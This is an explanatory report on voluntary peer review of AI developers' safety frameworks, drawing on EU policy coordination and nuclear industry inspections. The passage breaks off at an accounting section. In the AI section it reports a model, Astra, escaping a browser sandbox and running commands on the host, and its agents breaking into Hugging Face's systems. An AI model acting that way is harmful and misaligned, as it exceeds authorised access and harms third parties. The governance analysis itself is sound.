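# Voluntary peer review of frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

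## Safety frameworks and the ways outsiders can review them

Frontier AI developers ("developers" for short) are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many of them publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

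Each developer writes its own safety framework and mostly judges for itself whether it has followed it. Voluntary peer review is one proposal for changing that. Developers would agree to let other developers, or a shared body, assess them against standards the whole group accepts, and the reviewers would publish a rating of each company. European Union member states have reviewed one another's policies on similar terms since about 2000, and nuclear power station operators have inspected one another's plants for longer.

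### What a framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine elements that recur.

| Element | What the developer sets down | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of a dangerous ability at which new protections fall due | 9 |
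| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on model behaviour that hinder misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will stop releasing a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 |
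| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the framework, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

METR checked whether each framework includes an element, not how strong that element is. Every developer has some arrangement for accountability and some plan for updates. The elements missing from some frameworks are ones that could burden a developer. Four of the twelve set no conditions for halting development, and five do not commit to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing.

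Most frameworks center on if-then rules, which require the developer to take certain measures if a model has certain capabilities. OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks became relevant in August 2026 with a model it had named Astra. A model meets the rule's threshold, which OpenAI labels Critical, if it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

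OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the test had several stages. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks. Since the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI's staff built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold.

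The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI first announced, on 7 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and added monitors that check its reasoning and stop unauthorised actions. It also planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first.

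### How frameworks arose

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued the first one that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it described as a living document.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned two companies' practice into a promise by sixteen organisations. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) reproduces the text. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, Inflection AI, IBM, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, in which it would set thresholds at which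 a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it had arrived at them. The signatories also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risk below the threshold. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, days before the French summit (MLex, 2025).

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's latest available count: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. More than half of the twelve frameworks date only from 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Of the other eight signatories, six have no framework listed in METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised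 its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The number of published frameworks may have grown since December 2025, because California law now requires large developers to publish one.

### One rule under five kinds of scrutiny

The Seoul text commits signatories to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of the models, the adequacy of the framework, and the company's adherence to it. A developer that involves no outsiders can keep this commitment by saying so. But the text does separate three subjects of review that people often confuse. For example, someone who asks whether OpenAI's halt rule works could be asking about any of the three.

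A model evaluation tests whether Astra has reached the level at which the rule applies. Testers give the model tasks like the attack on the browser. They may learn a great deal about Astra without learning anything about how OpenAI acted once it had the results.

A compliance review checks whether a developer does what its own safety framework says. OpenAI's public statements leave room for argument about whether it halted as its framework requires. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, restarted a large training run on 28 August and declared the model Critical on 1 September. A reviewer would need to establish whether the duty to halt began when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level or only when it confirmed it.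 The reviewer would also need to know when OpenAI finished specifying its Critical standards, because that lifts the halt. If the standards were ready early, there may have been little or nothing to halt. A reviewer could settle these questions from internal records but not from blog posts.

An adequacy review assesses whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it. The word "specified" weakens OpenAI's rule because, read on its own, the rule stops applying once OpenAI has written down what adequate safeguards would be, which is easier than building them. Other passages of the framework partly address this by requiring safeguards during the development of any Critical model. But OpenAI also writes the standard, and its leadership can approve or reject its internal Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with a board committee overseeing those decisions.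 A reviewer could therefore find that OpenAI fully complied with a rule that is too weak, or that it broke a sound one.

In an audit, an independent outsider checks evidence, including internal records, against a fixed standard and gives a formal opinion. An auditor of OpenAI's halt rule would read training logs and the minutes of the meetings at which the company decided what to pause. In peer review, other members of a group, or a body they share, assess a member against standards the group accepts. This has little to do with the peer review of scientific papers, in which referees judge a manuscript. Engineers from Google DeepMind or Anthropic would know from experience what stopping a training run involves and whether OpenAI's Critical standards are realistic, but they would also be judging a competitor.

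"Adequacy" and "compliance" describe what a review assesses, while "audit" and "peer review" describe who conducts it and how. A peer review can assess adequacy, compliance or both. Much confusion about "external review" of AI companies arises because people don't specify what was reviewed, by whom or how. For example, a developer can truthfully announce that outsiders have assessed it when they only tested a model.

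### What "voluntary" and "benchmarked" add

A review is voluntary when a developer enters it by choice and may leave without legal penalty. The reviewers then see only what the developer agrees to show them, and they cannot stop it from changing the framework while they work. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August 2026. Anyone checking compliance must therefore first specify a version and a date.

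The revisions can also change what counts as a commitment. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reducing risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since the third version, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This argument has some merit, but the change leaves a compliance reviewer with less to check, especially since Anthropic describes the goals in its new safety roadmaps as public goals rather than hard commitments.

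Reviewers need a shared benchmark, which here means a standard for judging frameworks rather than the usual test of a model's abilities. Without one, they can only check whether each developer kept its own commitments, and the developer that promised least has the best chance of a clean record. For example, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic dropped its cyber category in version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic therefore has no cyber threshold to breach, whereas OpenAI has two. A review that checked only compliance would favour Anthropic on cyber risk for a reason unrelated to safety.

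Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may hold very different views of what good risk assessment is. It suggests that, in the short run, independent bodies might review developers' safety arguments and enforce quality "via voluntary mechanisms".

### Why the documents alone do not settle it

The strictness of the twelve public frameworks is hard to compare, first because developers use the word "critical" differently. OpenAI uses it for abilities that bring an unprecedented kind of threat. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" begin lower, at the point where a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Microsoft uses "critical" for the top of a four-step scale. Meta applies the word when a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophe scenarios, and promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon promises to apply appropriate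 safeguards once a model crosses a "critical capability threshold".

Developers also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns the help a model gives a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that most frameworks instead measure a new model against existing AI, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks look normal. The baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. For example, a developer might release a model that gives real help to a would-be attacker, a year after a rival released one that gave nearly as much. The new model adds a lot to what was available in 2021, so it may cross a threshold based on that year, but it adds almost nothing to what the rival's model already offered.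 The same paper notes that many thresholds don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, which matters a good deal in both cyber and biological risk.

Thresholds can also differ in kind. Anterola and colleagues class OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based, because they depend on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, because it depends on the additional harm to expect. One model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. To compare the two, they translate both into expected harm. For each route of attack they multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and by the damage of a success (h):

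expected harm = N × P × h

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from each route with and without AI, take the difference, add up the routes, and scale the total by how widely the developer releases the model. A new ability therefore yields a small figure if few attackers would use it or if it does little damage, however impressive it is in the laboratory. The method shows that developers' frameworks can be compared in principle, but the cyber calculation rests largely on illustrative values that the researchers chose themselves, and they judged the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any number. They also found no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic to OpenAI's Critical cyber level.

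Even a perfect comparison of the frameworks' texts would not show whether companies follow them. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, reviewed whether companies had kept their Seoul promises. It classed the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers, but could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs. The expert reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) stressed a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice. Five large developers have since published fuller frameworks, but these have not clearly closed the gap. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

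### The working parts of a review

A review that goes beyond reading has six parts: benchmark, evidence, judgement, rating, publication and response. For the halt rule, the benchmark might be that a framework must name the conditions under which development stops and give someone outside the product team the power to stop it. The evidence is whatever the reviewers are allowed to examine, from the public text to staff interviews and training logs. The judgement is their written view of how the evidence compares with the benchmark, for instance that the rule is clear about when a halt begins but vague about when it ends.

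A rating reduces that view to a grade or a number so that readers can compare developers. Publication determines who sees the rating and how much of the reasoning they see with it. The developer may then respond by tightening the rule or publishing a rebuttal, but under a voluntary scheme it can also do nothing.

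## The EU open method of coordination: how it works and what it achieved

The open method of coordination ("the open method") is a voluntary scheme in which EU member states agree on goals and indicators, report on their progress and review one another. A government can choose to do nothing after a review, and it faces no legal penalty if it misses the goals. The European Council, the regular summit of the member states' leaders, named and defined the method in Lisbon in March 2000. António Guterres, the Portuguese prime minister, called it "a true revolution in our working methods", Agence Europe reported.

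Later research supports the smaller claim that the open method changed how governments discuss and organise employment and social policy, and sometimes helped to change the policies themselves. Researchers have had much more trouble showing that it produced the jobs and school results it aimed for.

### The four elements

The definition fills one paragraph of the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000), which lists four elements:

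1. guidelines for the whole Union, with timetables for reaching the goals in the short, medium and long term;
2. where appropriate, quantitative and qualitative indicators and benchmarks, set "against the best in the world" and tailored to the needs of different countries and sectors;
3. national and regional targets and measures that turn the guidelines into policy;
4. periodic monitoring, evaluation and peer review, "organised as mutual learning processes".

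The summit's employment goal shows how these work together. The leaders wanted to raise the employment rate from 61% to as close as possible to 70% by 2010, and the rate for women from 51% to more than 60%. They asked each government to consider setting a national target that reflected its starting point. The European Commission, the EU's executive, would write a yearly progress report based on agreed indicators, and the leaders would meet every spring to discuss progress.

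The leaders prescribed the same method for research, enterprise policy, the information society and the fight against poverty. In enterprise policy, for example, they asked for a comparison of the time and cost of setting up a company in each country, with first results due by that December.

The second element contains an ambiguity that caused trouble later. The definition requires two kinds of benchmark, and the same government can do well on one and badly on the other. A benchmark taken from the best performer in the world measures how far behind a government is, while one tailored to a country measures how well it has done given where it started.

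### Why the EU did not simply legislate

In much of its common market, the EU works through binding law. The Commission proposes a law, ministers (and usually the European Parliament) adopt it, and member states must then apply it. The Lisbon goals extended to fields such as employment, education and welfare, where national governments held most of the power. *Facing the challenge* (High Level Group chaired by Wim Kok, 2004), an independent review of the Lisbon strategy requested by the European Council, noted that the EU had "no constitutional competence" in several of these areas. Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, led twelve politicians, business people, trade unionists and academics in the review.

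The Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 gave the EU a limited role in employment policy. It made the promotion of employment a "matter of common concern" that governments would coordinate among themselves, while the EU encouraged their cooperation and supported what they did (Sabato, 2012, *The Peer-Review Meetings in the European Employment Strategy*).

Governments also disagreed about what to do. Borrás and Radaelli (2010), in *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination*, argue that politicians typically settle on a procedure when they can't agree on the substance or on who should decide it. A government that wanted looser labour laws and one that wanted stronger protection for workers could both agree to report their employment rates every year. Vagueness makes such a deal easier to sign and may also make it harder to leave, since a government that withdraws breaks an agreement it has already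 made.

The method's timing was linked to the single currency. Monetary union limited what a government could do about unemployment on its own, but governments were wary of giving the EU more powers. They already had a model in the Broad Economic Policy Guidelines, a tighter form of economic coordination that the Maastricht Treaty had set up in preparation for the euro. Maria João Rodrigues, who coordinated the Lisbon summit, describes the choice more positively in *The Open Method of Coordination as a New Governance Tool* (2001), as a way to carry out a long-term strategy across many fields that faced structural change at once.

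The fair comparison for the open method of coordination is with governments acting separately, because a binding EU employment policy was not an option. By that standard, even a modest effect would be a gain.

### One cycle of the European Employment Strategy

The European Employment Strategy, which began in 1997, is the oldest use of the open method. It is also the easiest to follow, because the treaty sets out most of its steps.

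| Step | Who does it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission proposes, the Council of Ministers adopts | Common guidelines for all member states |
| National report | Each government | A plan for applying the guidelines |
| Peer review meeting | A host government, up to twelve others and independent experts | A published summary |
| Joint examination | The Commission and the Council of Ministers | The Joint Employment Report |
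| Recommendation | The Commission proposes, the Council of Ministers approves | Non-binding advice to a named country |

The first set of guidelines, for 1998, had nineteen, covering the employability of workers, entrepreneurship, the adaptability of firms and staff, and equal opportunities. After the first evaluation of the strategy, ministers cut them to ten and agreed to keep them stable for three years. Each government wrote its own report on how it was applying the guidelines, so the main evidence in the review came from the governments being reviewed.

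The peer review meetings run alongside this reporting. A government volunteers one policy that it considers a success, and the others come to find out whether it would work in their own countries. The name is a little misleading, because the other governments don't assess the host's record on employment. Under the Commission's procedure from 2005, as Sabato describes it, a government that wants to host submits a description of one or two pages, ideally of a policy with evaluation results or monitoring data. The Commission's employment department chooses six policies a year and, if more than twelve governments want to attend a meeting, decides which ones may come.

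A consultancy working for the Commission then selects an independent expert from each country. The host country's expert writes up to fifteen pages on how the policy works, what made it succeed and what went wrong. The other experts reply in up to five pages each, at least a week before the meeting.

The meeting lasts a day and a half. After the opening presentations, participants usually visit a place where the policy is in use and talk to the staff or the people it serves. They then split into small groups, where it is easier to ask awkward questions, and come back together to discuss what would help or hinder adopting the policy in their own countries. The consultancy sends a short summary within a week and a full one within about four weeks, and puts the papers online.

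The independent experts and the visit make it harder for a host to pass off a poor policy as a good one, but the host still chooses which policy to present. A government with one excellent training scheme and a very poor record on long-term unemployment can present the scheme, and nobody at the meeting is responsible for bringing up the unemployment record.

The Commission's staff and its consultancy do most of the organising. They set the calendar, send participants notes on what to prepare, choose the experts, run the discussions and write a yearly synthesis. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Peer reviews in EU social protection and social inclusion* mentions that the institute, a British research organisation, helped to coordinate the employment programme until 2008. A standing secretariat like this gives the meetings continuity and makes the papers comparable. It also has some influence,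 because it helps decide which successes the other governments see.

EU officials and national representatives compare each country's situation in a joint examination of the national reports (the "Cambridge review", in EU jargon). The Commission and the Council of Ministers write up the results in the Joint Employment Report. National ministers therefore help write a report on their own governments, and can press for milder wording. If a country is doing badly, the Commission can propose a recommendation to that country, which the ministers can approve. The country can ignore the recommendation without being fined or taken to court.

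In 2005 the EU lengthened the cycle from one year to three and merged the employment guidelines with those for economic policy. The peer review meetings stayed annual.

### Learning and fear of a bad ranking

There are two main accounts of how the open method could change anything without sanctions. In the learning account, a ministry finds out how another country solved a problem and adapts the solution. In an ambitious version of this account, summarised by Borrás and Radaelli, the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin argue that often neither EU officials nor any national government knows the right policy, so member states try different ones and the reviews spread whatever works.

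For a ministry to learn from a meeting, the official who attends has to understand why the policy worked and pass that knowledge to somebody at home with the power to use it. Sabato points out that often the official learns something but the ministry doesn't. Even a ministry that has learned may have good reasons not to act, such as cost or a coalition partner who opposes the idea.

In the pressure account, governments act because they don't want to look bad. The Kok group said that publishing each country's results would create "peer pressure". Such pressure can work even on a minister who already knows what to do. But it requires comparable figures, a public that notices them, and a ranking simple enough to put in a newspaper.

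These accounts conflict because learning and public ranking give governments different incentives. A government that comes to learn has reason to describe what went wrong at home, since others can only help with problems they know about. If it expects to be ranked publicly, it has reason to keep quiet about those failures and to lobby for indicators on which it does well. That silence also harms other governments, which can often learn as much from a failed experiment as from a successful one.

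The conflict is only partial, because a bad ranking may prompt a ministry to look for better ideas, and good rankings show which countries are worth visiting. Still, Borrás and Radaelli found that governments often learned less under the open method than they might have, because targets and monitoring from the top discouraged experiments. They also found that policies often converged less than they might have, because the method had only weak ways of dealing with governments that didn't do what they had agreed.

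Their remedy is to choose the purpose first. They sort policy problems by whether anybody knows what needs to be done and by how much countries would gain from acting together. Depending on the problem, they would use the open method for learning, for convergence, as a supplement to other methods, or not at all. For learning, they recommend reviews organised by theme, with good databases of national policies. For convergence, they want tighter reporting, independent evaluation of the national reports and vigorous pressure on governments that fail to comply.

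Coordination is harder when each party gains by defecting whatever the others do. Caroline de la Porte, who studies the power struggle between the Commission and member states, argues that soft methods work less well in such cases and where problems are deeply entrenched. Better information doesn't help much when everyone already understands the situation and still has an incentive to defect. Anthropic describes a similar situation when it argues that a careful developer gains little by pausing alone.

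### What happened to the targets

By the middle of the decade, employment had risen, but not fast enough. The Kok group put the employment rate at 62.5% in 1999 (somewhat above the figure leaders had used in Lisbon) and 64.3% in 2003. Seven of the fifteen older member states were on course for an interim target of 67% by 2005, but job creation had slowed, and the group saw a clear risk that the EU would miss its 70% target for 2010. Only two countries had passed the target of spending 3% of national income on research.

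The averages hid large differences in where countries started. In 2003, 43% of working-age women in Italy had jobs, compared with 72% in Sweden. Italy would have needed major social change to reach the EU target of 60% by 2010, which Sweden had already exceeded. A review that checked only whether countries had reached the target would have rated Sweden more highly, even though it had less to do.

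Education is a cleaner test because the goals were few and had a fixed date. In May 2003, education ministers adopted five benchmarks for 2010:

- no more than 10% of young people leaving school early;
- at least 85% of 22-year-olds with upper secondary education;
- a fall of at least 20% in the share of 15-year-olds who read poorly;
- at least 12.5% of working-age adults in lifelong learning;
- at least 15% more graduates in mathematics, science and technology.

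The Commission reported in 2011 that the EU had met one of the five, the benchmark for graduates.

One out of five is a poor score, but the way ministers set the benchmarks makes it less surprising. Several governments were suspicious of benchmarking, so to win them over the Commission explained that the benchmarks were targets for the EU as a whole. No single country could therefore fail one, and a minister whose schools were getting worse could point out that other countries shared responsibility for the average. The concession secured an agreement but removed much of the pressure that a benchmark is supposed to create.

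### The Kok report and the league tables

The Kok group concluded in its November 2004 report that the open method had "fallen far short of expectations" and that little or nothing happens unless member states compare themselves with one another in earnest. It blamed an overloaded agenda, poor coordination and conflicting priorities, but above all a lack of political will. National parliaments and citizens had taken too little part, so governments felt less pressure than they should have.

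The group didn't think binding law would have solved the problem. Governments were also late in putting EU directives into national law, and only five countries had exceeded the target. If countries delay even when the law obliges them to act, the lack of sanctions can't fully explain the open method's weakness.

Its most concrete complaint was that the Lisbon process had accumulated more than a hundred indicators, which made it likely that every country would come top on something. The group wanted the Commission to publish a yearly league table ranking all 25 member states on 14 indicators. The Commission would praise good performers and castigate bad ones, which the group called "naming, shaming and faming". Countries that had recently joined from a low base would get credit for progress even if they remained far from the targets.

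The group's own data suggest that 14 indicators would still have left governments room for excuses, because each could have cited the ranking it liked best. Among the fifteen older members, Sweden spent the largest share of national income on research and development but had the lowest rate of business investment. Spain had the highest rate of business investment and one of the lowest rates of research spending. The Commission could have prevented this by combining the indicators into one score, but it would have had to decide how much weight to give research relative to investment.

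National leaders disliked the idea for more immediate reasons. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, reportedly called naming and shaming "political suicide", according to *Gemengde reacties op rapport-Kok inzake toestand van "Lissabon"*, a news item on the Dutch site parlement.com. Wolfgang Schüssel, the Austrian chancellor, thought the EU would do better to compare itself as a whole with countries like India, China and the United States, which would have avoided ranking individual governments.

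The 2005 reform followed the group's call for simplification but moved away from public comparison. Borrás and Radaelli list four changes: the EU merged its separate guidelines, synchronised the processes, adopted the three-year cycle and made more of the review bilateral. Their list does not include a public ranking. With more bilateral review, governments dealt more with the Commission and less with each other, so peer review shrank just after the independent group had asked for more peer pressure.

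### What researchers found in national policy

Academic studies give the open method more credit than the Kok group did, though mostly for effects that no league table would have measured. Sabato reviews this literature, including work by Zeitlin, Martin Heidenreich and David Trubek, and finds broad agreement on the kinds of influence the method can have. The evidence is stronger for some kinds than for others.

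| What changed | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How governments work | Closer coordination between ministries; more involvement of groups outside government | Widespread agreement |
| Ideas and agendas | Aiming to raise employment as well as cut unemployment; terms such as "making work pay" | Several studies, with strong effects in newer member states |
| Specific programmes | Measures to prevent unemployment and get people into work in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands | More limited |

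Judging policy by the employment rate instead of unemployment can change what a government does. Early retirement reduces unemployment, because people who retire stop looking for work, but it also lowers the employment rate. A ministry that judges itself by the employment rate therefore has a reason to keep older people in work, while one that watches only unemployment may welcome their retirement.

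Borrás and Radaelli were more guarded, judging the method's effectiveness and legitimacy to be "largely unproved". They reviewed 52 journal articles that other scholars had cited at least once, along with books, dissertations and official documents. They found a mixed record of effects on national policy, thinking at EU level, EU law, and networks and public participation. They also found that the method places heavy demands on national administrations, which have to write the reports and coordinate many departments.

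The findings are similar in fields other than employment. Tamtik (2012), in *Rethinking the Open Method of Coordination*, reports significant learning effects in research policy, including more genuine dialogue and changes in how policymakers talk about research. This fits the argument about choosing a purpose, because one of the main research policy exercises, between 2003 and 2008, put mutual learning ahead of targets. However, these effects don't necessarily mean that research itself improved. Lelie and Vanhercke (2013) call the evidence on the method's tools in social policy mixed "at best".

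Defenders reply that many of the harshest assessments rest on no first-hand study of how the method works in practice, and that some rely on outdated evidence. This complaint is reasonable, and it applies to some extent to the Kok group, which had six months to review the entire Lisbon strategy. But it only weakens the case against the method, and defenders still have to show that policies changed because of it.

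It is hard to tell how much the employment process reduced unemployment. The European Council claimed in 2000 that the process had "enabled Europe to substantially reduce unemployment". But the first guidelines had been in force for little more than two years, and unemployment would probably have fallen anyway, since the same document describes the best economic outlook for a generation.

Even a change that matches an EU guideline exactly may have other causes. A minister who already wanted to reform unemployment benefits might cite an EU recommendation to get the reform through parliament. The open method would then have made some difference, since the reform might have failed without it, but not through learning or shame. Researchers who count matching reforms would treat this case the same as one where the minister got the idea at a peer review meeting.

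To assess the method's influence, Zeitlin's approach is to trace how particular decisions came about, following the debates and the people involved and weighing the method alongside other influences. Sandra Kröger suggests tracing the influence of each component separately, such as the guidelines or the peer review meetings. Both approaches are slow and produce plausible histories more often than firm estimates. Miriam Hartlapp notes that many studies assume that learning links the strategy to the changes in policy, without examining the steps in between.

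Maurizio Ferrera and Stefano Sacchi compared the open method's effects on employment and social inclusion policy in Italy, where the national institutions were much the same in both cases. They concluded that the method had a relatively significant effect of its own on employment policy and little on social inclusion. The employment process had a basis in the treaty, which pushed the Italian authorities to comply, and unemployment was also a more prominent political issue. The comparison can't separate those two explanations, but both suggest that a voluntary process works better when governments have an outside reason to take it seriously.

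### What the European Semester took over

The financial crisis and the debt crisis in the euro area convinced governments that they needed tighter coordination. In 2010 they set up the European Semester, a yearly cycle that brings together the EU's reviews of budgets, economic imbalances, employment and social policy. The first cycle ran in 2011. The EU part runs from November to June, and governments are supposed to work the EU's recommendations into their national budgets and laws from July to October.

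Much of the open method survives in the European Semester. The Commission still surveys the economy and proposes priorities, the Joint Employment Report compares countries, and the Council sends each country recommendations. The recommendations on employment and social policy remain non-binding.

The rules for budgets are much stricter. Governments in the euro area submit their draft budgets to the Commission before their own parliaments debate them. If the Commission recommends action against a euro country with an excessive deficit, the Council adopts the recommendation automatically unless a qualified majority of governments votes against it. This makes the action much harder to stop than under a normal vote, where a blocking minority is enough. The EU can also impose fines, and it fined Spain after the region of Valencia misreported its public finances.

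The Commission also checks a set of economic indicators each year and examines more closely any country that seems at risk of economic problems. In 2018 it examined twelve countries this way, including Germany and France. Countries with serious imbalances may have to take corrective measures and may face sanctions if they don't.

Governments thus accepted penalties where one country's mistakes could most directly damage the others, because a debt crisis in one euro country can spread to its neighbours. They did not accept penalties for employment or social policy, where failure mostly harms the country itself. The stricter rules have not made the Semester as a whole much more effective at changing national policy. Governments have a disappointing record of carrying out its recommendations, and that record has gradually worsened since 2011.

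## Peer review in nuclear power, accounting, chemicals and financial crime control

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and American nuclear operators discovered that, like euro-area governments, they depended on one another. Although one company ran the plant, the public and the regulators turned on the whole industry, which lost profits and slowed its expansion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the operators as "hostages of each other", a phrase from Joseph Rees's history of the period.

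The nuclear operators responded by setting up a body to inspect them all. Audit firms, chemical companies and governments fighting money laundering have also agreed to shared standards and some form of checking. The four schemes differ a good deal in who does the checking and what happens to a member that does badly.

### Nuclear power: ratings the public never sees

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that a plant could meet every regulatory requirement and still not be safe enough. It urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1991. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 and have funded it since.

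INPO judges plants against "performance objectives and criteria" that the utilities helped to write and then committed to meet, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO's evaluators visit each plant with experienced staff from other plants. They look at how people run the reactor day to day as well as at the paperwork. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), NRC chair Ho Nieh says the process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

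At the end of the review, INPO scores the plant from one (best) to four. It doesn't publish the scores, but the chief executives of the member companies hear about them in closed meetings. An executive with a poorly rated plant therefore has to face the heads of the other companies, who know that an accident at that plant would hurt their companies too.

Embarrassment is the main pressure on operators, but they also face pressure from their insurer and from the NRC. The operators jointly own the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. A bad inspection can therefore raise a company's premiums, and a company that left INPO would lose its insurance. The NRC can revoke a plant's licence. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by about 2000 INPO had twice shown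 the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Trout, again relying on Rees, describes how INPO got a plant owner's two most senior executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

INPO keeps its ratings secret from the public, but the NRC may still learn them. A chief executive who ignores INPO therefore risks the NRC finding out why INPO was worried.

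### What INPO's safety record shows

The United States has had no comparable accident since 1979. INPO's supporters often cite this record, which is some evidence that the plants became safer but much weaker evidence that INPO made them safer. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules in response to Three Mile Island, and operators, who had just seen how much money a single accident could cost, gained more than four decades of experience running reactors. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

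Emergency shutdowns are a better measure than accidents because they happen often enough to count. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says recovering from a simple shutdown costs the operator roughly $10 million. Operators therefore had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice on shutdowns, and it is hard to know how they would respond to advice that made a plant safer but less profitable.

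Trout offers a more useful comparison, between the industry before and after Three Mile Island. A 1975 change in the law required every operator to help pay if the costs of an accident anywhere in the country exceeded the responsible operator's insurance. This gave operators a direct financial stake in one another's safety four years before the accident, and an outside insurer already monitored them, but they still didn't create an effective system for policing one another. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, suggests that they needed a catastrophe and premiums due in advance, and he counts the episode in favour of insurers owned by their policyholders. He concedes that it is hard to tell how many accidents there would have been without the earlier insurer.

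Trout's before-and-after comparison suggests that shared risk isn't enough to make companies inspect each other. It is weaker evidence of INPO's own effect, because INPO started at about the same time as the NRC became stricter.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI from voluntary safety schemes, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that such schemes can apply companies' expertise to new risks, and make recommendations to two AI consortia and to national regulators. Their evidence includes incident statistics and case histories, but they chose two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety, and both have powerful regulators. The cases can therefore show how a successful voluntary scheme works, but not how often such schemes succeed or whether they would succeed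 without a powerful regulator.

INPO is now struggling to recruit new reactor companies. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Camacho found that only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that new companies haven't seen the gains in reliability and tend to regard INPO as more red tape.

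The NRC plans to cut its own inspections of power plants, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture so strong. The cuts could weaken peer review if INPO's authority depends on the regulator. Neil Gunningham and Rees, whom Trout cites, argue that companies keep up self-regulation only while they face a lasting threat of stricter rules.

### Accounting: auditors who audited each other

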